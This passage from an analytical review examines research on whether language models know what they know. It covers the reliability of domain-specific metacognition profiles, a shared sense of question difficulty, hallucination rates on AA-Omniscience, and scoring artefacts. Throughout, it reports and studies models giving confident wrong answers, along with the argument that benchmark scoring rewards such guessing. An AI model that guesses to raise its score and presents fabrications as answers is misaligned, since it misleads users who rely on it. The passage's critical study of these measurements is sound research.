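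Cacioli tested precision by randomly splitting each model's questions into halves and calculating every score on each half. Overall AUROC correlated at 0.87 between the halves, so models that did well on one half usually did well on the other. For the profiles, the median correlation was only 0.16, and a second way of summarising the splits gave 0.08.

Half a test is less reliable than the whole, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

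reliability of the full test = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

The correction raises the reliability of the profiles from 0.16 to 0.27 and that of the overall score from 0.87 to 0.93. Some of the 0.27 probably comes from the ordering that the models share, since a model that follows the average pattern in both halves will seem to have a repeatable profile. If so, the part specific to each model is even less reliable.

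The main cause is the small number of errors. A typical combination of model and group had 20 wrong answers, and one had only two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, made just seven errors in natural science. Its AUROC there was 0.485, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.889 on applied questions. Cacioli concluded that the difference wasn't sampling noise because the 95% interval for science was only 0.470 to 0.497. The interval is probably so narrow because all seven errors had the same top confidence, in which case redrawing them at random changes nothing. One more error, at very low confidence, would raise the AUROC to about 0.55.

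A low correlation shows that the Atlas can't measure models' profiles, but models may still have them. By a rough estimate from the general version of the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require about 11 times as many questions, or around 2,700 per group, and MMLU has only 987 suitable questions in the humanities. Harder questions would help because they produce more errors, but a profile on hard questions may not match one on ordinary questions.

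Two findings hint that the profiles aren't pure noise. Models from the same developer's family had more similar profiles (an average correlation of 0.41) than models from different families (0.09), although only the Anthropic models were significantly alike when Cacioli tested each family separately. When GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions again three months later, its six scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the first set. But both comparisons reuse the same questions. Related models may miss the same ones, and a model may repeat its own errors, so scores can agree even if new questions would give a different profile.

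### A false profile from missing values

The first version of the Atlas described GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as failing in a distinct way. Its confidence varied more than any other model's but was almost unrelated to whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.53. Because the smaller GPT-oss-20B did much better, Cacioli concluded that how a developer trains a model matters more than its size.

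The model hadn't produced most of those numbers. When the scoring program couldn't find a confidence in a reply, it recorded 50, as it did for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers. Mixed with genuine high scores, these 50s made the confidence look highly variable and hid its link to correctness. On the 518 answers that Cacioli could still use, AUROC was 0.80, among the best in the Atlas. The corrected version withdraws both claims.

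An error of this kind can also create differences between domains. The share of missing scores ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so the artificial values weakened the signal more in some domains than in others. Removing them doesn't fully solve the problem, because the remaining questions aren't a random sample and only two errors remain in formal reasoning.

### Better monitoring or fewer errors?

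A newer version of a model can have a higher AUROC because it reports lower confidence in the errors it still makes, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older version's score. To separate these two explanations, Cacioli took the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70. The Atlas records how many of these the newer model got right and how its confidence changed on the rest.

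| Older and newer model | AUROC | Questions | Now right | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 → 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708 → 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798 → 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.734 → 0.769 | 135 | 47% | −1.8 points |

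Gemma's improvement came mostly from greater knowledge. Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that its predecessor had got right, and its average confidence on them was still high, at 91. Opus 4.5 corrected far fewer errors, but its confidence on the remaining ones fell, which Cacioli counts as a gain in monitoring.

The gain may depend less on self-knowledge than the word "monitoring" suggests. Opus 4.5's confidence also fell by 7.8 points on the questions it had corrected, almost exactly as much as on those it still got wrong. Its confidence had apparently dropped on questions that are hard for models like it, whether or not it now answered them correctly. That is enough to raise AUROC, because hard questions make up a larger share of a model's errors than of its correct answers.

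### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), Cacioli looked for differences between kinds of thinking instead of subjects. Twenty models answered 524 items in six tasks adapted from psychology experiments. One task defined invented words such as "blicket" and asked the model to generalise from them. Another asked which of two numbers is larger, such as 0.000999 or 0.00100. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. The main score was

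withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Delta is high when a model can pick out its errors and about zero when it treats all its answers alike. Cacioli sorted the results into three types, defined by keeping at least 95% of answers, keeping at most 10%, or having a delta of at least 15 points.

Eight of the 20 models showed the same type on all six tasks, but only two of those eight selectively withdrew their errors on every task. The other six were stable because they treated nearly every answer the same way. Five kept almost all their answers, and DeepSeek-R1 withdrew almost all of its answers. The remaining twelve models changed type between tasks, which may be evidence that most models judge themselves better on some tasks than on others.

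The evidence for the other twelve is weak because they made so few errors. Cacioli's most dramatic example is Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose delta ranged from 8 points on the learning task to 93 on the one that included comparing numbers. On the latter task, Sonnet got 86 of 88 items right, so its delta depends on two errors, both of which it withdrew. If it had kept one of them, its delta would have been 43. On the learning task, the published rates imply that it withdrew 2 of 13 errors. If Sonnet were equally likely to withdraw an error on either task, a contrast at least this strong would still occur about 6% of the time, and this was the largest contrast among 20 models. GLM-5's delta of 59 points on the social reasoning task likewise depends on only five errors, three of which it withdrew.

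Each model also answered every item only once, so we don't know how many of these choices would change in a second run. The types depend heavily on Cacioli's thresholds. Moving them by 5 points changes the classification of nine or ten of the 20 models. Scores on the six tasks were only moderately consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.54). Cacioli sees this as a sign that monitoring is partly specific to each task, but noise in the scores would also lower consistency.

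### Corrections to the Battery

*Screen Before You Interpret*, a later paper (Cacioli, 2026), undermines the counts further. It reports that the program scoring the sixth task, which asked for written answers, compared them with the key character by character. Of the 168 answers the program marked wrong, 83 were right. For example, it rejected "(1+√5)/2" because the key listed "golden ratio". DeepSeek-R1 also declined to answer 71 of that task's 72 items, and the program recorded these refusals as wrong answers that the model had confidently kept.

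The counts of eight and twelve include the faulty task, so they no longer stand as published. On the other five tasks, Cacioli classified each model by whether its choices to keep or withdraw answers carried usable information about correctness. Only six of the 20 classifications came out the same in at least 90% of random half-samples. (The Battery's results also failed to predict the same models' AUROC in the Atlas, a mismatch covered later.)

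The corrected data are better evidence about how readily models withdraw answers, because that measure doesn't depend on a handful of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 got 93.4% and 93.8% of the 452 remaining items right. Gemini withdrew none of its 422 right answers and 3 of its 30 wrong ones, while GPT-5.4 withdrew 53 of 424 right answers and 11 of 28 wrong ones. The models had nearly equal accuracy on the same questions, so knowledge can't explain why GPT-5.4 withdrew so many more answers. In the original results, Gemini kept nearly all its answers on every task, as we would expect from a general disposition.

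### A shared sense of difficulty

A model could reach an AUROC of 0.75 by sensing which questions are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about itself. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models know more than that. They took questions from six benchmarks and removed something helpful from most of them, such as a Wikipedia passage, the answer options or a worked solution. Before answering, each of 20 models predicted, yes or no, whether it could get the question right without that help.

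Comparing these replies is harder than it seems. Suppose one model says yes to 90 of 100 questions and another says yes only to the 10 easiest, all of which the first model also accepted. They may agree completely about which questions are harder than others, but the ordinary correlation between their replies is just 0.11 because their thresholds are so far apart. Moran and Whiting used a method that allows for this, called *tetrachoric factor analysis*:

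1. For each pair of models, count the questions on which both say yes, only one does, or neither does.
2. Assume that each model has a hidden, continuous sense of how answerable a question is, which follows a bell curve, and that it says yes above some threshold. The share of questions it says yes to determines the threshold.
3. Find how strongly the two hidden scales must be correlated to produce the observed number of questions on which both say yes. In the example, the answer is 1.
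4. Collect the correlations for all the pairs and look for a few underlying scales, called factors, that could produce them.

If one factor accounts for most of the variation, the models rank the questions in nearly the same order and differ mainly in where in that order they stop answering yes. To measure how large a factor can be by chance, Moran and Whiting shuffled each model's replies among the questions and repeated the analysis.

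| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48% | 17% |
| LegalBench (contract clauses) | 36% | 31% |

Moran and Whiting conclude that models share a single sense of difficulty on factual questions. They argue that the second factor is partly an artefact, because a model that says yes to almost everything or almost nothing reveals little about how it orders questions. This interpretation is reasonable for the first two benchmarks but less convincing for the legal one, where the second factor is nearly as large as the first and both exceed what shuffling produces. Moran and Whiting treat the mathematics and programming results as exploratory because the replies didn't fit the assumed bell curves well.

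The shared sense of difficulty isn't very accurate. On SQuAD, one factor also dominated the models' actual results, and its correlation with the confidence factor was 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 when Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed or got the same result. Some of that fall is automatic, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range, but users would most need a warning on the questions that remain. On LegalBench, the correlation was close to zero even with every question included.

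A model's threshold for saying yes seems to be partly general. Models that said yes unusually often in one setting tended to do so in others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Better knowledge doesn't seem to explain this, since a model's overall confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy. However, the ten correlations behind the 0.5 figure come from only two benchmarks, with three sets of replies about competition mathematics and two about SQuAD. Four of the ten compare replies within a single benchmark, so they aren't evidence that the tendency carries over between domains.

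### Do models know their own strengths?

If a model has knowledge of its own abilities, its confidence should say something about how it will do compared with other models. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. Claude should then be more likely than usual to be the one that gets it right. Moran and Whiting call this *pairwise calibration*. For each pair of models and each question, they record two differences:

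confidence difference = A's reply − B's reply (yes = 1, no = 0)

performance difference = A's result − B's result (right = 1, wrong = 0)

They then calculate Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between the two differences over all the questions. It is positive if the more confident model tends to do better and zero if confidence is unrelated to which model succeeds.

The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. These values are slightly too high to be chance, but self-knowledge isn't the only possible cause. Suppose two models rank questions the same way by difficulty, but one is more accurate and says yes more often. On easy and very hard questions, the models give the same replies and get the same results. On moderately hard ones, the stronger model says yes and succeeds, while the weaker one says no and fails. The differences in their replies then match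 the differences in their results, even though neither model knows anything specific to itself.

Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of models with similar accuracy. The correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition problems. They conclude that a model's confidence describes other models' performance about as well as its own.

In a smaller test, they asked one or two typical models per benchmark the same yes-or-no questions 20 times and used each model's share of yeses to predict which questions it would get right. The average reply of all the models was a better predictor in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, AUROC was 0.62 for the model's own replies and 0.75 for the group's. This fits the claim, but averaging over many models also cancels out individual mistakes, so the group's average could predict better even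 if each model had some private knowledge.

The design may also miss weak self-knowledge. In the main experiment, each model gave one yes or no per question, so the analysis would record no difference between two models that both said yes, even if one was 55% confident and the other 95%. The lack of a detectable signal is therefore stronger evidence against large differences in self-knowledge than against small ones.

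### The mathematics exception

On MATH, confidence seemed to contain real self-knowledge, even in pairs of equally accurate models. When Moran and Whiting divided the pairs by type, they found the signal almost entirely in pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, where the median correlation was 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant signal.

The reasoning models often worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting detected this with a simple program that flagged replies with at least three of five features, such as numbered steps, mathematical notation and phrases like "which gives". They had no independent labels for testing the program, but they checked samples by hand and describe the difference between the two kinds of model as "not subtle".

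They don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing one's abilities without using them. The distinction may matter less to a user, since a model that tries a problem, notices that it is stuck and says so has given an honest warning. But this works only where the model can tell from its attempt whether it succeeded, as it often can in algebra. A model that recalls the wrong diet for a patient with pancreatic cancer may see no sign of the error.

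The models' written explanations also contained information that their yes-or-no replies left out. A basic statistical model used features such as hedging words, self-corrections and length, taken from the question and the explanation before the reply. On LegalBench, it predicted whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right with an AUROC of 0.79, while Gemini's own replies scored 0.47, about chance. The comparison somewhat favors the statistical model, which was trained on other questions with known results and reached 0.66 from the wording of the question alone. The explanations still improved its predictions considerably, and longer explanations generally accompanied wrong answers.

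### General confidence in models and people

In these studies, the evidence for a general disposition comes mainly from how confident the models are. The clearest case is Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the Atlas, which Cacioli found stated exactly 100% confidence on 96% of the questions. Its accuracy ranged from 26% in formal reasoning to 55% in the humanities, so its confidence can hardly have depended on what it knew. Models with less extreme confidence are harder to judge. Half of the models in the Atlas gave a confidence of 90 or more on at least 91% of the questions, but many of them also answered about 90% correctly.

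Much less evidence supports the claim that each model has its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses in self-knowledge. The Atlas profiles from one half of the questions barely match those from the other half, and the Battery's largest contrasts depend on two to five errors. If Moran and Whiting are right that models mostly rely on a shared sense of difficulty, stable profiles may be rare. Overconfidence in medicine would then be mostly a domain effect, caused by questions that look easier to all the models than they are.

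The number of models also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Twelve of the 33 models in the Atlas come from Google and eight from Anthropic, and models from one developer often share training data and methods. A correlation across 33 models may therefore reflect differences between a few developers.

Research on people shows a similar contrast between levels of confidence and self-knowledge, though with more dispute. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* tested participants in several domains and found a strong tendency for people who were more confident in one domain to be more confident in the others. Liu and colleagues note that psychologists have long disagreed about whether the ability to recognise one's own errors is also general. Some studies have found a common factor across domains, but Cacioli cites a 2014 study by Fleming and colleagues in which damage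 to the front of the brain impaired people's judgement of their own accuracy in some domains but not others. Noise complicates this dispute too, because imprecise scores make any ability look more domain-specific than it is.

The participants in *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs* also became less confident in their abilities in every domain after the tests, by an amount that depended on how they had done in each one. The Atlas and the Battery can't show whether models do the same, because every question came in a fresh conversation. A simple test would be to show a model its marked answers from a medical exam and a law exam, then ask new questions in both subjects. If it had done badly only in medicine but became less sure about both, its response to feedback would be a general disposition, unlike the participants'.

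## Public leaderboards that count abstention

Strong models got most of the questions in the Atlas and the Battery right, so they made too few errors to compare. AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, doesn't have this problem. At launch, the most accurate models answered only 39% of its 6,000 questions correctly. It also lets models say they don't know, and its *hallucination rate* is how often they give a wrong answer instead. This rate seems to measure disposition directly, since it leaves out the questions a model gets right.

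### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write the questions in *AA-Omniscience* from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 also revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on one document. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law became one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues then tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard. Because of the hard-easy effect, a set chosen this way makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions.

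Models answer from memory, without web search. According to the prompt, they should give only the answer, and admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly, but the prompt doesn't specify how much better. A second model sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible answers also counts as not attempted.

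With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* unattempted questions, the three main measures are

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its accuracy is 40%, its hallucination rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%, and its index is 10. Any two of these measures determine the third:

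index = accuracy − hallucination rate × (100 − accuracy)

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index of zero, and that index would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. But even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

### Results at launch

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, and only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. In this table, the index scores marked "about" follow from the other two columns:

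| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 were equally accurate on the same questions, but GPT-5 was much more likely to answer wrongly when it didn't know. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew far less than either and guessed far less often. Among open models, larger ones were generally more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter.

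The leading model varied by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 in business; and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues reasonably conclude that users should choose a model for their own field.

The index also depends on knowledge, so these results don't show that the models' dispositions vary by domain. Suppose a cautious model has a hallucination rate of 50% in every domain and a bolder one 60%. In health, the cautious model gets 40% right and the bolder one 45%, so they score 10 and 12. In law, both get 40% right, so they score 10 and 4. The leader changes even though each model's tendency to guess is the same in both domains. Hallucination rates for each domain would be more informative, but the published domain charts show only the index, rescaled within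 each domain from red for the lowest score to green for the highest.

### Version 1.1 and the current standings

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised the question set. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's description of its methods, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The firm removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model and renamed the index the *net score*.

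Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models scored an average of 2 points lower on the new version, although the models hadn't changed. The median drop was 0.6, so a few must have lost much more than the rest. Removing easy questions lowers the net score but has no direct effect on the hallucination rate. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25, its net score is 25 and its hallucination rate is 50%. Without ten of the questions it got right, its net score falls to 17, but its hallucination rate is still 25 ÷ 50. This is an advantage of the hallucination rate as a measure of disposition. The new and corrected questions can still change it, so rates from the two versions aren't strictly comparable.

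At the beginning of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard's page, showed two very different ways of reaching a high score. The figures marked "about" or "at most" follow from the published ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49% | 4% | at most 46 |

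The most accurate model, Fable 5.1, therefore still guesses often when it doesn't know. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions and abstained or answered partially on only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was about 9 points less accurate but gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions. It combines fairly high accuracy with a low hallucination rate, which no model did at launch.

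Google's models have changed the most. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, so it was probably around 80% or higher. Less than a year later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains on the firm's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. The change in questions and grading is unlikely to explain a fall from about 80% to 4%, since most models' scores barely moved. Greater knowledge doesn't easily explain it either, because Argon still didn't answer at least half of the questions correctly. Google seems to have made its models much more willing to abstain, though the leaderboard can't show how.

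### Does the hallucination rate isolate a disposition?

Dividing by the number of questions a model didn't answer correctly adjusts for its level of knowledge, but not for which questions remain. A model is more likely to guess when the subject of a question looks familiar. In *HalluHard*, models tended to guess more often about obscure real paintings than about invented ones.

Suppose a model has one rule for questions it can't answer. If the names in a question are familiar, it guesses 80% of the time, and otherwise it guesses 20% of the time. All its guesses are wrong. It answers 100 questions in each of two domains and gets 40% right in both:

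| | Familiar-looking questions it can't answer | Unfamiliar-looking questions it can't answer | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 45 | 15 | 36 + 3 = 39 | 65% |
| Medicine | 15 | 45 | 12 + 9 = 21 | 35% |

The model seems nearly twice as ready to make things up about law, even though it has the same rule and accuracy in both domains. The legal questions might be about minor details of famous cases, and the medical ones about drugs the model has hardly encountered. Two models with the same rule can also have different hallucination rates within one domain, because they fail to answer different questions.

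The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. A model like Fable 5.1 gets about 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on or partially answers the other 10. If it learned the answers to five of those 10, it would still give 22 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22 ÷ 32 (69%) to 22 ÷ 27 (81%). Its net score would also rise, from 46 to 51.

This quirk affects the firm's overall Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. In the example, the five new answers would add 0.5 points for accuracy and subtract about 0.6 for hallucination, so the model's index score would fall slightly even though it had learned more.

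Differences in the remaining questions probably can't explain the largest gaps, though. They could explain the contrast between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon only if Carbon either knew or found unfamiliar nearly everything Fable got wrong, which is unlikely because Carbon knows less overall. A gap of 5 or 10 points is much harder to interpret. Researchers could check by comparing the models only on questions that neither answered correctly, but they would need the individual answers. The 600 questions published at launch would average only 100 per domain, which Jackson and colleagues warn is too few for reliable domain results.

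### Matching models on knowledge

Comparing models with equal accuracy is another way to adjust for knowledge. In *KGHaluBench*, Gemma-2-9B gave about twice as many wrong answers as Llama-3.1-8B, although the two had the same knowledge score.

That score, called *alignment*, is a loose measure. The benchmark has models write an overview of about 200 words on an entity from Wikidata, a large public database, and include three specific facts. A reply is aligned if its meaning and wording are similar enough to an existing description of the entity. A model could pass by writing plausible generalities about an actor without giving his correct birthplace.

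A second check covers the three facts in the aligned replies. Llama missed or misstated 52.46% of them and Gemma 51.67%. This makes it more likely that the two models know roughly the same amount and that Llama is just more willing to abstain.

Another pair shows why the second check is necessary. The published rates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both had an alignment of about 44%, yet Sonnet hallucinated on about 7% of the questions and Qwen on about 53%. The two models probably weren't matched in knowledge, so this even larger gap may overstate the difference in disposition. In the aligned replies, Sonnet missed or misstated only 33% of the facts, compared with 48% for Qwen, and it abstained on 49% of the questions, probably including some about entities it knew. Sonnet's lower error rate could also mean that it answered mainly about famous entities, whose details are easier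 to recall.

Matching is therefore most useful when two measures of knowledge agree. Even so, equal scores don't mean that two models know the same things, and *KGHaluBench* generates new questions for each assessment, so the models may not have been asked the same ones. The published results also aren't divided by subject, so Gemma could guess more readily in some domains than in others.

### How scoring could reward guessing

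If many models guess too readily in every domain, the cause is probably something they share. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that the cause is the way developers and researchers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so guessing raises its expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

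Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. The ten cover science, mathematics, programming and many other subjects, so the incentive to guess is much the same across subjects. If developers train and select models to do well on such tests, the models should develop a general habit of guessing rather than one specific to medicine or law.

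The same paper explains why errors should vary with knowledge. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. A domain with many rarely mentioned facts should therefore produce more errors. On this account, a model is likely to be wrong where its knowledge has gaps, and the scoring used in later training determines whether it admits that it doesn't know.

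The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models those incentives cause. The paper reviews how benchmarks are scored but doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. All developers face much the same public benchmarks, yet hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience now range from 4% to at least 69%, so the incentives evidently don't force a model to guess.

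Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer would lose t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.)

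AA-Omniscience's net score has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. The prompt doesn't include this threshold. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% sure will score lower without being any less honest about its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that when the threshold is unstated, no single model will generally be best. Some of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon could therefore come from how they interpret an instruction that being wrong is worse than abstaining.

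Benchmarks are slowly beginning to account for abstention. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in the review, and adds an option to decline. But the version of that exam in the firm's main Intelligence Index still counts only right answers.

Stated thresholds would also make a good test across domains. Researchers could ask several models the same medical and legal questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the prompt supplies the probability of being right, but here the model would have to estimate it. At the 90% threshold, at least 90% of the answers a model gives should be right. If only 70% were right in both subjects, the model would have a general tendency to answer too readily. If 90% were right in law but only 60% in medicine, the problem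 would be specific to medicine.

That test would reveal a disposition but not its cause. To find out whether scoring produces it, researchers could train two variants of one model on the same mathematics questions, rewarding both for right answers but penalizing only the second for wrong ones. They could then ask both variants medical and legal questions that neither can answer. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the first variant should guess more than the second in both subjects, even though this training included no medicine or law.

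In the closest existing evidence, Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training reduced abstention even outside the subjects it emphasises. This fits the theory, because developers often base that training on rewards for right answers. But reasoning training also changes how a model works through a question, so separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies only the reward.

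## Checks on scoring and on how confidence is asked for

Most studies, including AA-Omniscience, use a program to mark answers, and the program's mistakes can look like traits of the models. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions correctly. It answers 50 in a word or two, each with an average token probability of 0.9, and the other 50 in full sentences, each with an average of 0.7. A program that accepts only close matches to the answer key will mark the full sentences wrong. The model will then score an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 1, so it will seem to recognise all its errors, although it made none. If legal questions draw longer answers than geography questions, the model will also seem to know less about law.

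### A finding that came from the scoring program

Scoring errors of this kind produced the main finding of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. Cacioli gave four small open models 8,000 trivia questions at each of seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials, and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. The second version of the paper used the information ratio to measure self-monitoring.

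That version reported that less accurate models monitor themselves better. Accuracy and the information ratio ranked the four models in opposite orders, a rank correlation of −1.00. But the scoring program accepted an answer only if it matched an entry in the answer key or closely resembled one in spelling. Cacioli compared the program's scoring with 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. It tended to reject right answers given inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote much longer answers than others.

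In July 2026, Cacioli published a third version with a better program, which also accepts an answer if the words of a correct entry appear in it in sequence. Its agreement with human judgements was 0.86, up from 0.76. These are the results for one set of questions, TriviaQA, before and after the correction:

| Model | Accuracy | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 |
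| Mistral-7B | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 |

Mistral, the model with the longest answers, fell from first to third on the information ratio. The ratio's correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions (0.00). Cacioli withdrew the claim. The evidence for it was weak even before the correction, because with only four models a perfect correlation, positive or negative, arises by chance 8% of the time. A correlation at least as strong as 0.80 in either direction arises by chance a third of the time.

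Mistral's AUROC also fell, from 0.855 to 0.792, so the answers that the first program wrongly rejected probably had lower confidence than the ones it accepted, as in the invented example. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of link between scoring errors and confidence distorts comparisons of confidence measures. Scoring errors unrelated to confidence can pull AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any particular measure. If a factor such as length affects both scoring and confidence, however, some measures will look better than they are. In the paper's experiments, scoring by word overlap made answer length look like a competitive measure of confidence, but length came last when a language model judged the answers.

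Language models also agreed best with people on a sample of 450 answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them as judges, but warn that a judge may have its own biases, such as a bias towards a certain writing style. If a model writes differently when it states high confidence, such a bias could create a new false link between stated confidence and the judge's scores.

The finding about domains held after the correction and became more uniform. Science and technology had the lowest information ratio for all four models, from 0.08 for Gemma to 0.26 for the Llama base model. In the second version, Gemma's weakest domain had been geography. The corrected result fits the Atlas, where natural science was one of the two groups with the lowest discrimination. Since all four models share the weakness, it is a domain effect and is little evidence of any one model's disposition. Gaps in the models'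 knowledge of science may also contribute.

The link between the information ratio and the benefit of abstaining became stronger. If each model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident, accuracy rises by 26 points for the Llama base model and by 17 for Gemma. The information ratio now ranks the four models' gains perfectly. This is less impressive than it sounds, because both figures come from the same confidence scores and the same marks. (The paper still has a sentence saying that Mistral benefits most from abstaining, which the corrected figures contradict.)

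In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers the new program still rejected were right, and this share was 2.4 times as high for some models as for others. Small differences between models, or between domains whose answers differ in length, could therefore still come from scoring errors.

### Keeping an answer and rating it

Even when scoring is correct, the way confidence is asked for may affect the results. Twenty models took part in both of Cacioli's larger projects. In the Battery, they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. In the Atlas, they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Cacioli calculated AUROC for both and found a rank correlation of .00 between them, so models that were better at recognising their errors in one format were no more likely to be better in the other.

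| Model | Keep-or-withdraw choices | AUROC with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of its right answers | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers | 0.765 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | Kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers | 0.745 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones | 0.505 |

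Noise in the stated confidence doesn't explain the mismatch. Cacioli had the same 20 models rate their answers to a second sample of MMLU questions, which shared few questions with the first, and results from the two samples correlated at 0.88. The Battery's scores are noisier, but even if their reliability were only 0.5, a perfect relationship between the two formats would still produce a correlation of about 0.7.

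The comparison also covers only 20 models, so the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from roughly −0.45 to +0.45, and a moderate relationship is still possible. The tasks changed along with the format, since the Battery's puzzles have little in common with MMLU's exam questions. A cleaner test would collect both kinds of response about the same answers.

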